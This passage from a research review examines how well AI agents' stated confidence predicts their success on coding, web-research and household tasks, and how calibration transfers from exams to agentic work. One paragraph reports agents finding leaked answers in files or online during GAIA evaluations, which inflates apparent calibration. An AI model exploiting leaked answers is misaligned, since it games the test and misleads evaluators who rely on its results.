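In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding tasks in a row, with a dollar at stake on each. They drew half the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and half from 193 that all of them had failed. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could see these results when deciding on later contracts.

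The models responded very differently to failure. GPT-4.1 kept predicting success at almost the same rate, kept accepting contracts, and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose because it had become more cautious. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't learned which tasks it could do.

Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. The models were risk-averse and generally accepted contracts only above some confidence threshold, so a small drop in confidence could push many contracts below it. Even after nine offers, every model's average estimate was above the true 50%. A developer who watched only which contracts such an agent accepts could think it had become well calibrated when its stated confidence was still too high.

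These contracts covered single functions. Agents may bid differently on work that takes hours, because a failed attempt would also waste the time spent on it.

### Evidence that calibration is improving

The main evidence for progress comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested fifteen models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with its full record of the task still in view. They prompted it to consider factors such as whether it had run into errors and whether the task was clear.

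Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially the Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was notably well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Calibration was much worse on τ-bench, where every agent was severely overconfident. Only the newer Claude models had improved on it, and only modestly.

Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench, but it started low. For most models, setting aside the least confident attempts worked no better than setting aside attempts at random. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

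Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same study's public leaderboard, helps explain why calibration improved. It gives overall figures for each of the fifteen agents across the two benchmarks, and five of them show the pattern.

| Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 50.3% | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.64 | 0.57 |

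Across all fifteen agents, the correlation between success rate and calibration (1 − ECE) is about 0.91. Most of the agents would be about as well calibrated if they had simply stated 80% confidence on every task. For each of the twelve with success rates below 75%, ECE would change by no more than 12 points. This comparison is rough because the figures combine two benchmarks, but it suggests that much of the improvement in calibration came from agents succeeding more often rather than adjusting their confidence to the task.

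Accuracy is only part of the explanation, though. The three most accurate agents succeeded on 79% to 80% of tasks and had ECEs of 0.15 to 0.20, worse than the ECE of the agent that succeeded on 74.6%. The most accurate agent and one that succeeded on only 27.9% of tasks tied for the lowest AUROC, 0.54.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in April and May 2026, so the trend may not hold for later models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

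### The same model on different tasks

The two studies that seem to disagree both tested Claude Opus 4.5. It was well calibrated on GAIA but overconfident by 34 points on SWE-bench Pro. The studies could both be right, because the same model can be well calibrated on one set of agentic tasks and badly calibrated on another.

Task difficulty probably explains much of this, as it does for exam questions. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' test completed 22% to 35% of their tasks, while the best agents on the Princeton leaderboard completed about 80%.

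Other recent tests fit this explanation. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, ran GPT-5.1 on simulated shopping, household and website tasks, including versions with vague instructions. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five task sets under all three prompts, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66. The tasks were hard for the agents, with average success below 30% across the study's five models. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on long, specialised tasks and found that their predictions were too high on average. Giving the agents more information had the largest effect on their results and also improved their calibration.

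But difficulty can't explain why confidence differs so much between two models with similar success rates. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini's average estimate of its chance of success before an attempt was 99% and Claude's was 64%, although their success rates were only 5 percentage points apart.

The prompt also affects confidence. Telling the assessor to look for bugs lowered its average confidence by 12 to 15 points on the same patches. Rabanser and colleagues' prompt listed possible problems for the agent to consider and let it see every error message from the attempt. Kaddour and colleagues' assessor saw only the finished patch and couldn't run it. An assessor with less evidence of failure could easily be more confident.

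Asking an agent for its confidence can also affect its performance. In Matsnev's tests, average success fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as the prompts asked for more information about uncertainty at each step, even though this change was only meant to measure the agent. Asking once, at the end, seems safer. In *BrowseConf*, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30.5% of web research questions correctly when it also had to state its confidence, close to its official score of 30.0%.

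### What faulty answer keys do

As on exams, an agent can look overconfident because the grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of all its attempts, a perfectly calibrated agent will appear overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks with their results on the 26 that remained after faulty tasks were removed. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks, and calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability, but the agents were still severely overconfident. With only 26 tasks, some of the remaining calibration error may be due to chance.

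Coding benchmarks have similar problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a February 2026 post in which OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured frontier coding ability. Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Such tests would exaggerate the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured on this benchmark.

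Tests can also err by passing a faulty patch. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) warns that this may happen on SWE-bench, whose test suites can be incomplete. An agent that was confident in such a patch would then appear better calibrated than it is.

Leaked answers also make agents look better calibrated than they are. The Princeton leaderboard team found three weaknesses in its GAIA setup while preparing the final version of its study. A file the agent could access contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and agents could find copies of the answers online. An agent that looks up the answer will probably be both right and confident. The team fixed these weaknesses, but older results from similar setups may still overstate calibration.

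Faulty tests could explain the overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro only if they rejected correct patches very often. For GPT's average confidence of 73% to be accurate, 38 of its 65 failed patches (58%) would have to be correct. The share would be 71% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. Smaller numbers of faulty tests could still lower the AUROC, because a correct patch that the tests reject counts as a failure even though high confidence in it was justified.

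### Search agents rank their answers well

Agents that answer hard questions by searching the web are also overconfident, but their confidence is a much better guide to whether they are right. The two models in *BrowseConf*, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, were right at most 53% of the time when they stated 90% to 94% confidence, and almost never right when they stated less than 70%.

The study used this ranking to decide when the agent should try again. It first chose a confidence threshold on a separate set of questions, so the method didn't require the agent's stated confidence to match its actual accuracy. If the agent's confidence in an answer was below the threshold, the agent started over, up to ten times. If no attempt reached the threshold, the agent submitted the answer it was most confident in.

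With this method, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 33.8% on a single attempt to 52.1%, using an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 29.5% to 41.3% with 5.7 attempts, compared with 36.7% for the most common of ten answers. An agent's confidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, even when it is badly calibrated.

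*Last Step Matters* also found that stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones well, in five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 on BrowseComp, its Chinese version and *Humanity's Last Exam*, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished patches on SWE-bench Pro.

One likely reason is that a search agent can often see whether it has succeeded. BrowseComp's answers are easy to check, so an agent that has found a page matching every clue has good reason to be confident. A patch can look right and still break something elsewhere in the codebase, and the assessors on SWE-bench Pro couldn't run tests to check for this.

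The search agents' confidence was far less informative before the end. Halfway through, no signal in *Last Step Matters* had an average AUROC above 0.60, and after 90% of the steps all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help. The study attributes this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of attempts included at least one clear change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per attempt.

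In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and later 95%. The early estimates were about searches that the agent soon abandoned, so they were little help in predicting how the attempt would end.

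### Is it better to ask before or after?

For single questions, asking a model for its confidence after it answers usually works better than asking before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after they answered questions on facts, logic and maths. Confidence after answering was better calibrated and more informative in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest and largest in maths, where working through a problem can reveal a mistake. However, Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

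On SWE-bench Pro, estimates of an agent's success made before the attempt separated successes from failures better than ordinary reviews made afterwards. The AUROC was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues find the pattern suggestive because the assessor had less information before the attempt. They suspect that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task.

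One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal browser option without being able to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the assessor gave 82%, but the patch failed.

On SWE-bench Verified, estimates made after submission had a significantly higher AUROC than those made after the first tool call for four of the ten models. For the search agents, the final estimate was far better than any earlier one. Asking for an estimate afterwards seems to help most when finishing the task produces evidence about whether the answer is right. It may help little or even do harm when the agent only has output that looks finished.

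An agent's confidence estimate before an attempt can reflect only how hard the task is for it, while a later estimate can also reflect how the attempt went. To separate the two, Hathidara ran a small Qwen agent several times on each task in ALFWorld, the household simulation. Before training, the agent's confidence predicted success at close to chance level, and its ECE was 0.42. After training on the outcomes of its own attempts, its ECE fell below 0.12 and it could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, though telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was still harder.

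If an agent's confidence reflects only the difficulty of the task, a user can still use it to decide which tasks to give the agent. It won't help the user choose between two patches for the same bug, because both patches would get the same score.

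## Has transfer from question answering to agentic tasks been tested?

Transfer has been tested only in part. No published study seems to have compared the same models' calibration on multiple-choice questions and on agentic tasks. The closest experiment fitted a correction on one set of tasks and applied it to another. A correction fitted on multiple-choice questions ranked GPT-4.1's attempts at agentic tasks about as well as one fitted on those tasks, but its probabilities were less reliable. For GPT-4o, the average error in these probabilities was as high as 32 percentage points.

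### A correction fitted on one task and used on another

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment with an agent that could search the web and write and run Python code. They gave it up to 500 tasks from each of eight datasets. Seven contained questions, and the eighth was GAIA, the test of web research and file handling, which supplied 165 tasks. A model judge marked each final answer right or wrong.

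At every step, the researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. From these they computed 48 features of the whole attempt:

- 19 describe how the token probabilities change within and between steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are over the attempt.
- 5 describe the number of steps and their length.

A logistic model turns these features into a probability of success:

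confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b.

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and the constant b sets the general level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights and b to attempts with known outcomes and call the fitted model a calibrator. One version uses all 48 features, and a reduced version drops those that add little.

In one GAIA task, the agent had to find the maximum length in metres of an animal in a National Geographic video. It answered 1.3, and the right answer was 1.8. The token probabilities in its last step averaged 0.93, but the calibrator gave the attempt a confidence of 0.28.

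The researchers then trained calibrators on one dataset and tested them on others. They trained one on GPT-4.1's attempts at MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that is also multiple-choice. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the reduced version of this calibrator had an ECE of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a calibrator trained on that exam. The MMLU-Pro calibrator ranked the attempts about as well, with an AUROC of 0.645 compared with 0.644, but its probabilities were far too high.

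It did much better on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Its ECE there was 0.028, compared with 0.055 for a calibrator trained on StrategyQA itself.

### Is the answer format to blame?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result on *Humanity's Last Exam* to a difference in reasoning between multiple-choice and open questions. They suggest that transfer to StrategyQA worked because its answers are also short and fixed. But a difference in success rates could produce the same results, since confidence calibrated on tasks where the model mostly succeeds is too high on tasks where it mostly fails. The calibrator keeps the constant b it learned on the old tasks, so it doesn't adjust for this difference.

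The full set of transfer results lets us compare the two explanations. This table shows how the reduced MMLU-Pro calibrator did on the other seven datasets, next to calibrators trained on each of them. The success rates are estimates.

| Tested on | Answers | Estimated success rate | ECE, trained on MMLU-Pro | ECE, trained there | AUROC, trained on MMLU-Pro | AUROC, trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
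| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 83% | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| SimpleQA | Free | 80% | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | Free | 90% | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | Free | 72% | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| GAIA | Free | 40% | 0.204 | 0.142 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Free | 40% | 0.282 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Mostly free | 10% | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

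The estimates come from the published Brier scores. If a calibrator's confidence is too low by about the same amount everywhere, its Brier score is roughly its squared ECE plus s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. For example, the calibrator trained on *Humanity's Last Exam* had a Brier score of 0.602 and an ECE of 0.690 on MMLU-Pro. That makes s(1 − s) about 0.126 and the success rate about 85%. For GAIA and GPQA, the calculation gives a success rate of either 40% or 60%. The lower figure is more plausible, because the agent's average token probability was about 40 points above its success rate on both benchmarks.

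The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro has a higher ECE on datasets whose success rates are further from MMLU-Pro's 85%. Answer format explains the results less well, since SimpleQA has free-form answers and the MMLU-Pro calibrator still had a lower ECE there than a calibrator trained on SimpleQA.

Calibrators trained without answer options also failed on the same datasets. The one trained on SimpleQA had ECEs between 0.30 and 0.39 on GPQA, GAIA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, but no higher than 0.08 on the other four. The one trained on *Humanity's Last Exam* instead gave confidence that was much too low on easy tasks, with an ECE of 0.75 on MATH500.

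In Zhang and colleagues' plot of the features, attempts at MMLU-Pro and *Humanity's Last Exam* lie close together. This also fits the success-rate explanation, because a calibrator trained on one set of attempts will give the wrong probabilities on another set with similar features but a very different success rate.

Success rates don't explain everything, though. The MMLU-Pro calibrator's average confidence fell from 85% to about 60% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which made it overconfident by about 50 points rather than 75. So the features reflected some of the extra difficulty. On GPQA, the calibrator's ranking was also worse than that of a calibrator trained on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.71. This may be because the most useful features differ between tasks. On GPQA, they were mainly those of the first and last steps, whereas on SimpleQA they were more varied.

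The calibrator trained on *Humanity's Last Exam* also did less well than its very low ECE of 0.031 suggests. Its Brier score was 0.090, about what it would have scored by stating 10% confidence in every answer.

### From multiple-choice questions to GAIA

For GPT-4o, a calibrator trained on GPQA seems to transfer very well to the agentic tasks in GAIA, with an ECE of 0.067, or 0.048 for a reduced version of the calibrator. This is transfer from open-ended questions, because Zhang and colleagues removed GPQA's usual multiple-choice options to make it harder. The success rates on the two benchmarks were also similar, at roughly 25% on GPQA and 20% on GAIA when estimated by the same method.

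The MMLU-Pro questions kept their answer options, so they provide the closest published test of transfer from multiple-choice questions to agentic tasks. The table shows GAIA results for the reduced calibrators. Zhang and colleagues report the last two rows for only one model.

| Trained on | ECE, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | ECE, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.204 | 0.68 | 0.321 | 0.79 |
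| GPQA without options | 0.134 | 0.54 | 0.048 | 0.75 |
| SimpleQA | 0.327 | 0.61 | 0.118 | 0.64 |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.69 | – | – |
| The seven other datasets combined | 0.118 | 0.65 | – | – |

For both models, the MMLU-Pro calibrator ranked GAIA attempts better than a calibrator trained on any other single question set. This also held for the versions with all 48 features. Its lead over the MATH500 calibrator was 0.02 to 0.04, which could be chance with only 165 tasks. Still, training on questions with answer options doesn't seem to have harmed the ranking.

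The probabilities were less reliable. With all 48 features, the MMLU-Pro calibrator had an ECE of 0.126 for GPT-4.1, better than the 0.169 of a full calibrator trained on GAIA. But the reduced version's ECE was 0.204. For GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.251 with the full version and 0.321 with the reduced one. GPT-4o's larger errors may be explained by its success rate, which fell further than GPT-4.1's between the two datasets, from about 80% on MMLU-Pro to about 20% on GAIA.

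For GPT-4.1, by contrast, the GPQA calibrator had a fairly low ECE on GAIA, probably because the agent had similar success rates on the two datasets, but its AUROC of 0.54 was close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained calibrators on knowledge questions alone and on reasoning questions alone. Both had ECEs of about 0.26 on GAIA. Training on all seven question sets together lowered the ECE to 0.118, below the 0.142 from training on GAIA. The combined set contained about 3,400 attempts, compared with GAIA's 165. It also included both easy and hard questions, so the calibrator could learn which features tend to accompany a low success rate.

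However, an ECE difference of 0.024 on 165 tasks could easily be due to chance. The calibrator trained on GAIA also had the better AUROC and a Brier score of 0.233, compared with 0.245 for the combined calibrator. Predicting the agent's overall GAIA success rate for every task would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, so neither calibrator did much better than that.

The agent could use tools and take several steps even on MMLU-Pro, so none of these experiments used an ordinary exam. If a model answers each question in a single step, the features that describe changes between steps are all zero, and a calibrator trained on those answers can't learn how to use them. The results also concern token probabilities and may not apply to stated confidence.

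### Can a model learn to predict its success on new tasks?

Kadavath and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer in 2022. They trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, from the question alone. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the model learned to predict a probability of about two thirds. They then tested the predictor on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

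The table gives results for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. One version trained only on TriviaQA, and the other on the first four tasks in the table. Neither trained on GSM8K, the school word problems.

| Tested on | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
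| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model predicted quite well which arithmetic problems it would solve, but its predictions were less accurate on the other new tasks. Its calibration on new tasks was often poor, usually because it was underconfident. On LAMBADA, it gave almost every item a low probability of being answered correctly. Training on all four tasks improved AUROC and Brier score on GSM8K, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on that task.

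P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, which is relevant to agents that look things up. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K, good hints raised P(IK) more than bad ones did.

Training can also improve stated confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on questions from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, and checked how often answers with the same level of agreement were right. The models learned to state this accuracy as their confidence.

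On new questions from the same datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. Transfer to other subjects was weaker. The model's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. AUROC improved by 0.04 to 0.06 on all three.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested a second way of expressing confidence, in which a model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training models to state their confidence didn't reliably improve these choices, or vice versa. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both. It also improved Llama's stated confidence, but Llama's comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

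Both confidence tasks used short questions and differed only in how the model had to express its confidence. If training doesn't transfer between them, developers can't assume that it will transfer to long tasks with tools.

### Does the size of the error carry over?

A model's calibration error can change greatly even between sets of questions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.121 on SimpleQA, 0.454 on GPQA and 0.656 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Adding these errors to the estimated success rates gives average confidences of about 92%, 85% and 76%. From SimpleQA to *Humanity's Last Exam*, confidence therefore fell by about 16 points while the success rate fell by about 70.

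*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error in reasoning models with every prompt it used. The correlation was almost perfect for Gemini and weakest for Claude. A model's success rate on a new task may therefore predict its calibration error on that task better than its calibration error on an earlier exam does.

Some biases keep the same direction across formats. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own on MMLU, with or without answer options. Confidence also rose by up to 19.5 points on GSM8K and up to 10.9 on TruthfulQA. Agents may well share this bias, but its size varies too much to predict from exam results. Tools add to the variation. Xuan and colleagues found that search raised a model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running Python lowered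 it.

### Do models keep their order?

Some models are generally more confident than others. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to reply only yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six datasets covering general knowledge, MMLU-Pro, law, maths and scientific programming. Across five sets of replies about general knowledge and maths, the models that said yes most often in one set also tended to do so in the others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

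Moran and Whiting didn't test agentic tasks, and they found that a model's share of yes replies was only weakly related to its accuracy. A model's rank by overconfidence should still partly carry over to new tasks if both its usual level of confidence and its relative ability do.

The researchers also tested whether models can identify their own strengths. When Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should do better on such questions if the replies reflect self-knowledge. Across pairs of models, this effect was tiny, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in overall performance. Models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard, so one model's replies predicted another's performance about as well as its own. In maths, a model's replies did predict its own performance better, but only because reasoning models had solved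 the problems before replying.

The earlier P(IK) experiments found slightly more self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models to predict which questions they could answer, then compared their predictions on questions that only one of them had answered correctly. Each model gave a probability about 6 points higher for the questions only it got right than for those only the other got right. So the models had learned mostly how hard questions are in general, and only a little about their own abilities.

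If confidence mainly reflects how hard a question is for models in general, one model may have a higher AUROC than another only because it fails on questions that most models get wrong. That advantage could disappear on agentic tasks, where the model may fail for other reasons.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives an example of habitual confidence. Six models had to identify an answer written by a teenager, and their average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%. The confidence scores predicted which model had replied much better than they predicted whether it was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when right, with a correlation of just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong.

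Model rankings can also change from one set of questions to another. In Oliveira's small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was about as informative as Gemini 2.5 Flash's on the numerical questions. On the factual questions, Claude's confidence scored 88 out of 100 and Gemini's scored 41, and much of this difference came from penalties for giving nearly the same confidence every time. Gemini scored 88 on the numerical questions, but its two scores come from different formulas, so the 47-point drop doesn't measure a change in calibration.

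Liu and colleagues knew of no work on whether a single mechanism lies behind a model's self-assessment in different subjects.

### What would a direct test need?

Research on agents' confidence is recent. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found almost no work on agents from before 2024. The existing studies of agents weren't designed to compare calibration on agentic tasks with calibration on exams. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, and two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six. Princeton's leaderboard covers fifteen agents but has no multiple-choice exam. Barkan and colleagues tested models on short programming problems and long agentic ones, but neither set was multiple-choice.

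A direct test would need many more than three models. If a study of 20 models found a correlation of 0.5 between calibration on exams and on agentic tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. The real uncertainty would be larger, because models from the same company tend to resemble each other.

The researchers would also need to separate calibration from ability. On Princeton's leaderboard, success rate and calibration had a correlation of about 0.9. Suppose the same is true on exams, and that success on exams and success on agentic tasks also have a correlation of 0.9. Calibration in the two settings could then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, just because more capable models are better calibrated in both. The study would have to show that exam calibration predicts agentic calibration better than exam accuracy does.

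Researchers could find out where calibration stops transferring by changing one part of the task at a time. They could give models the same questions with options, then without options, then with tools, before moving on to long tasks. The request for confidence should be worded the same way throughout.

The agents' setup should also stay the same across models, because the information agents receive affects their calibration. According to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, researchers need about five runs of each configuration to compare performance reliably.

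Such a study could take 5,000 hours of running time. Testing 20 models five times on each of 200 agentic tasks would require 20,000 attempts, and attempts in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests took up to 15 minutes each. A smaller first step would be to give a multiple-choice exam to those of the fifteen models on Princeton's leaderboard that are still available, and ask for their confidence in the same words as in the leaderboard's tests.

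## How can an agent's confidence be tested and corrected before anyone relies on it?

Nobody has directly tested whether calibration on multiple-choice questions carries over to agentic tasks, so users need to test an agent's confidence on the kind of work it will do before relying on it. They first decide what they will use the confidence for, then collect outcomes on realistic tasks and check whether confidence separates successes from failures. If it does, they can correct the confidence scores, test the correction on other tasks, choose a threshold for acting and watch for changes.

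### Start with the decision

Suppose a company gains 1 point when an agent completes a task, loses 4 when it fails, and gets 0 if the agent declines. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive when p is above 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same rule for grading exams. To make t the confidence at which guessing starts to pay, the grader deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 4 points when t is 0.8.

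An agent that states 0.9 confidence seems to clear this threshold, with an expected gain of 0.5 points per task. But if it succeeds on only 35% of the tasks where it states 0.9, the company loses an average of 2.25 points per task.

The threshold also depends on what happens when the agent doesn't act. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) considers an agent that can hand a task to a person. If a right action has no loss, a wrong one has a loss of w, and using the person's time has a loss of h, then acting has the lower expected loss when the chance of success, p, is above 1 − h/w. When w is four times h, the threshold is 0.75 instead of 0.8. Overconfidence lowers the threshold in practice. An agent that always overstates its chance of success by 15 percentage points, and acts when its stated confidence is above 0.75, will act whenever its true chance is above 0.60.

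It is risky to let the model itself weigh the harm of a mistake against the drawbacks of handing over a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its decisions. This ranged from about 53% to above 100%, so some models would usually hand over even when a prediction was almost certain to be right. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as handing over raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Switching on extended reasoning as well raised the share to 79%.

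*CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots, separates the model's confidence from the decision about how to respond. The model estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and a table of penalties set by the operator determines whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. The operator can then change the penalties without changing the model's confidence.

The decision also determines which kind of uncertainty to measure. A shopping agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because the customer forgot to give a size, and only the missing size is a good reason to ask the customer. Matsnev had agents rate the two kinds separately. On household tasks, half of which had details removed, these agents scored 73% higher than agents asked for a single confidence on a combined measure of catching vague requests and avoiding needless questions.

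### Collect outcomes from the real setup

The user should test the agent on tasks like the ones it will get, with the same model, prompt and tools it will have in use. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a separate model that predicts an agent's success from the record of its actions. Even within one benchmark, that model's probabilities stayed calibrated on some new agents but not on others. The user should therefore make any improvements to the prompt before collecting outcomes, such as adding the request to look for bugs that reduced overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro.

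A confidence threshold chosen on one set of multiple-choice questions can fail on another. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested small open models on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For five models, Shen applied to TruthfulQA the thresholds that had been chosen on ARC-Challenge to keep the error rate among accepted answers to 20%. All five models exceeded that limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

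The user should also record confidence at the moment it will affect a decision. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters*, average confidence was 77%, but 31% of attempts succeeded. At the end, average confidence was 65%, which was 34 points too high. Subtracting 34 points from the halfway estimates would leave them about 12 points too high.

### How many tasks are enough?

If an agent succeeds on a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

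√(s(1 − s)/n).

If a confidence bin holds 25 tasks and the agent succeeds on half of them, the standard error of the success rate is 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so it falls to 5 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400.

The usual standard error formula is misleading for small samples. If all 25 tasks succeed, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead. For 25 successes out of 25, both give a 95% interval that starts at about 87%. Even with 100 tasks, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in their simulations.

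Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than attempts at new tasks. In the extreme case, where every attempt at a given task ends the same way, five attempts at each of five tasks give no more information than one attempt at each. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is then 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for 25 different tasks.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check models that predict patients' outcomes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates it with 100 simulated calibration curves for a covid-19 model. Each curve uses 100 simulated patients whose outcomes follow the model's probabilities exactly, yet chance alone pulls the curves away from the diagonal. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events,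 such as deaths, and ideally 200 or more. If failures count as the events, an agent that fails 10% of the time would need 1,000 tasks to reach the minimum.

### Check discrimination before correcting anything

A correction is worth fitting only if the agent's confidence contains some information about whether it will succeed. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Pinocchio* for their confidence estimator, a small model that reads a question and another model's answer. They recommend first testing it on labelled examples from the user's own application. If it still ranks answers well but its probabilities are off, a simple correction is enough. If the ranking has also got worse, the estimator needs more training.

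A high AUROC can be misleading, because successful attempts often differ from failed ones in ways unrelated to confidence. Matsnev multiplied together GPT-5.1's confidence at every step, and the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94. Multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so the score mostly reflected the attempt's length. A user should therefore compare an agent's confidence with simple alternatives such as the number of steps.

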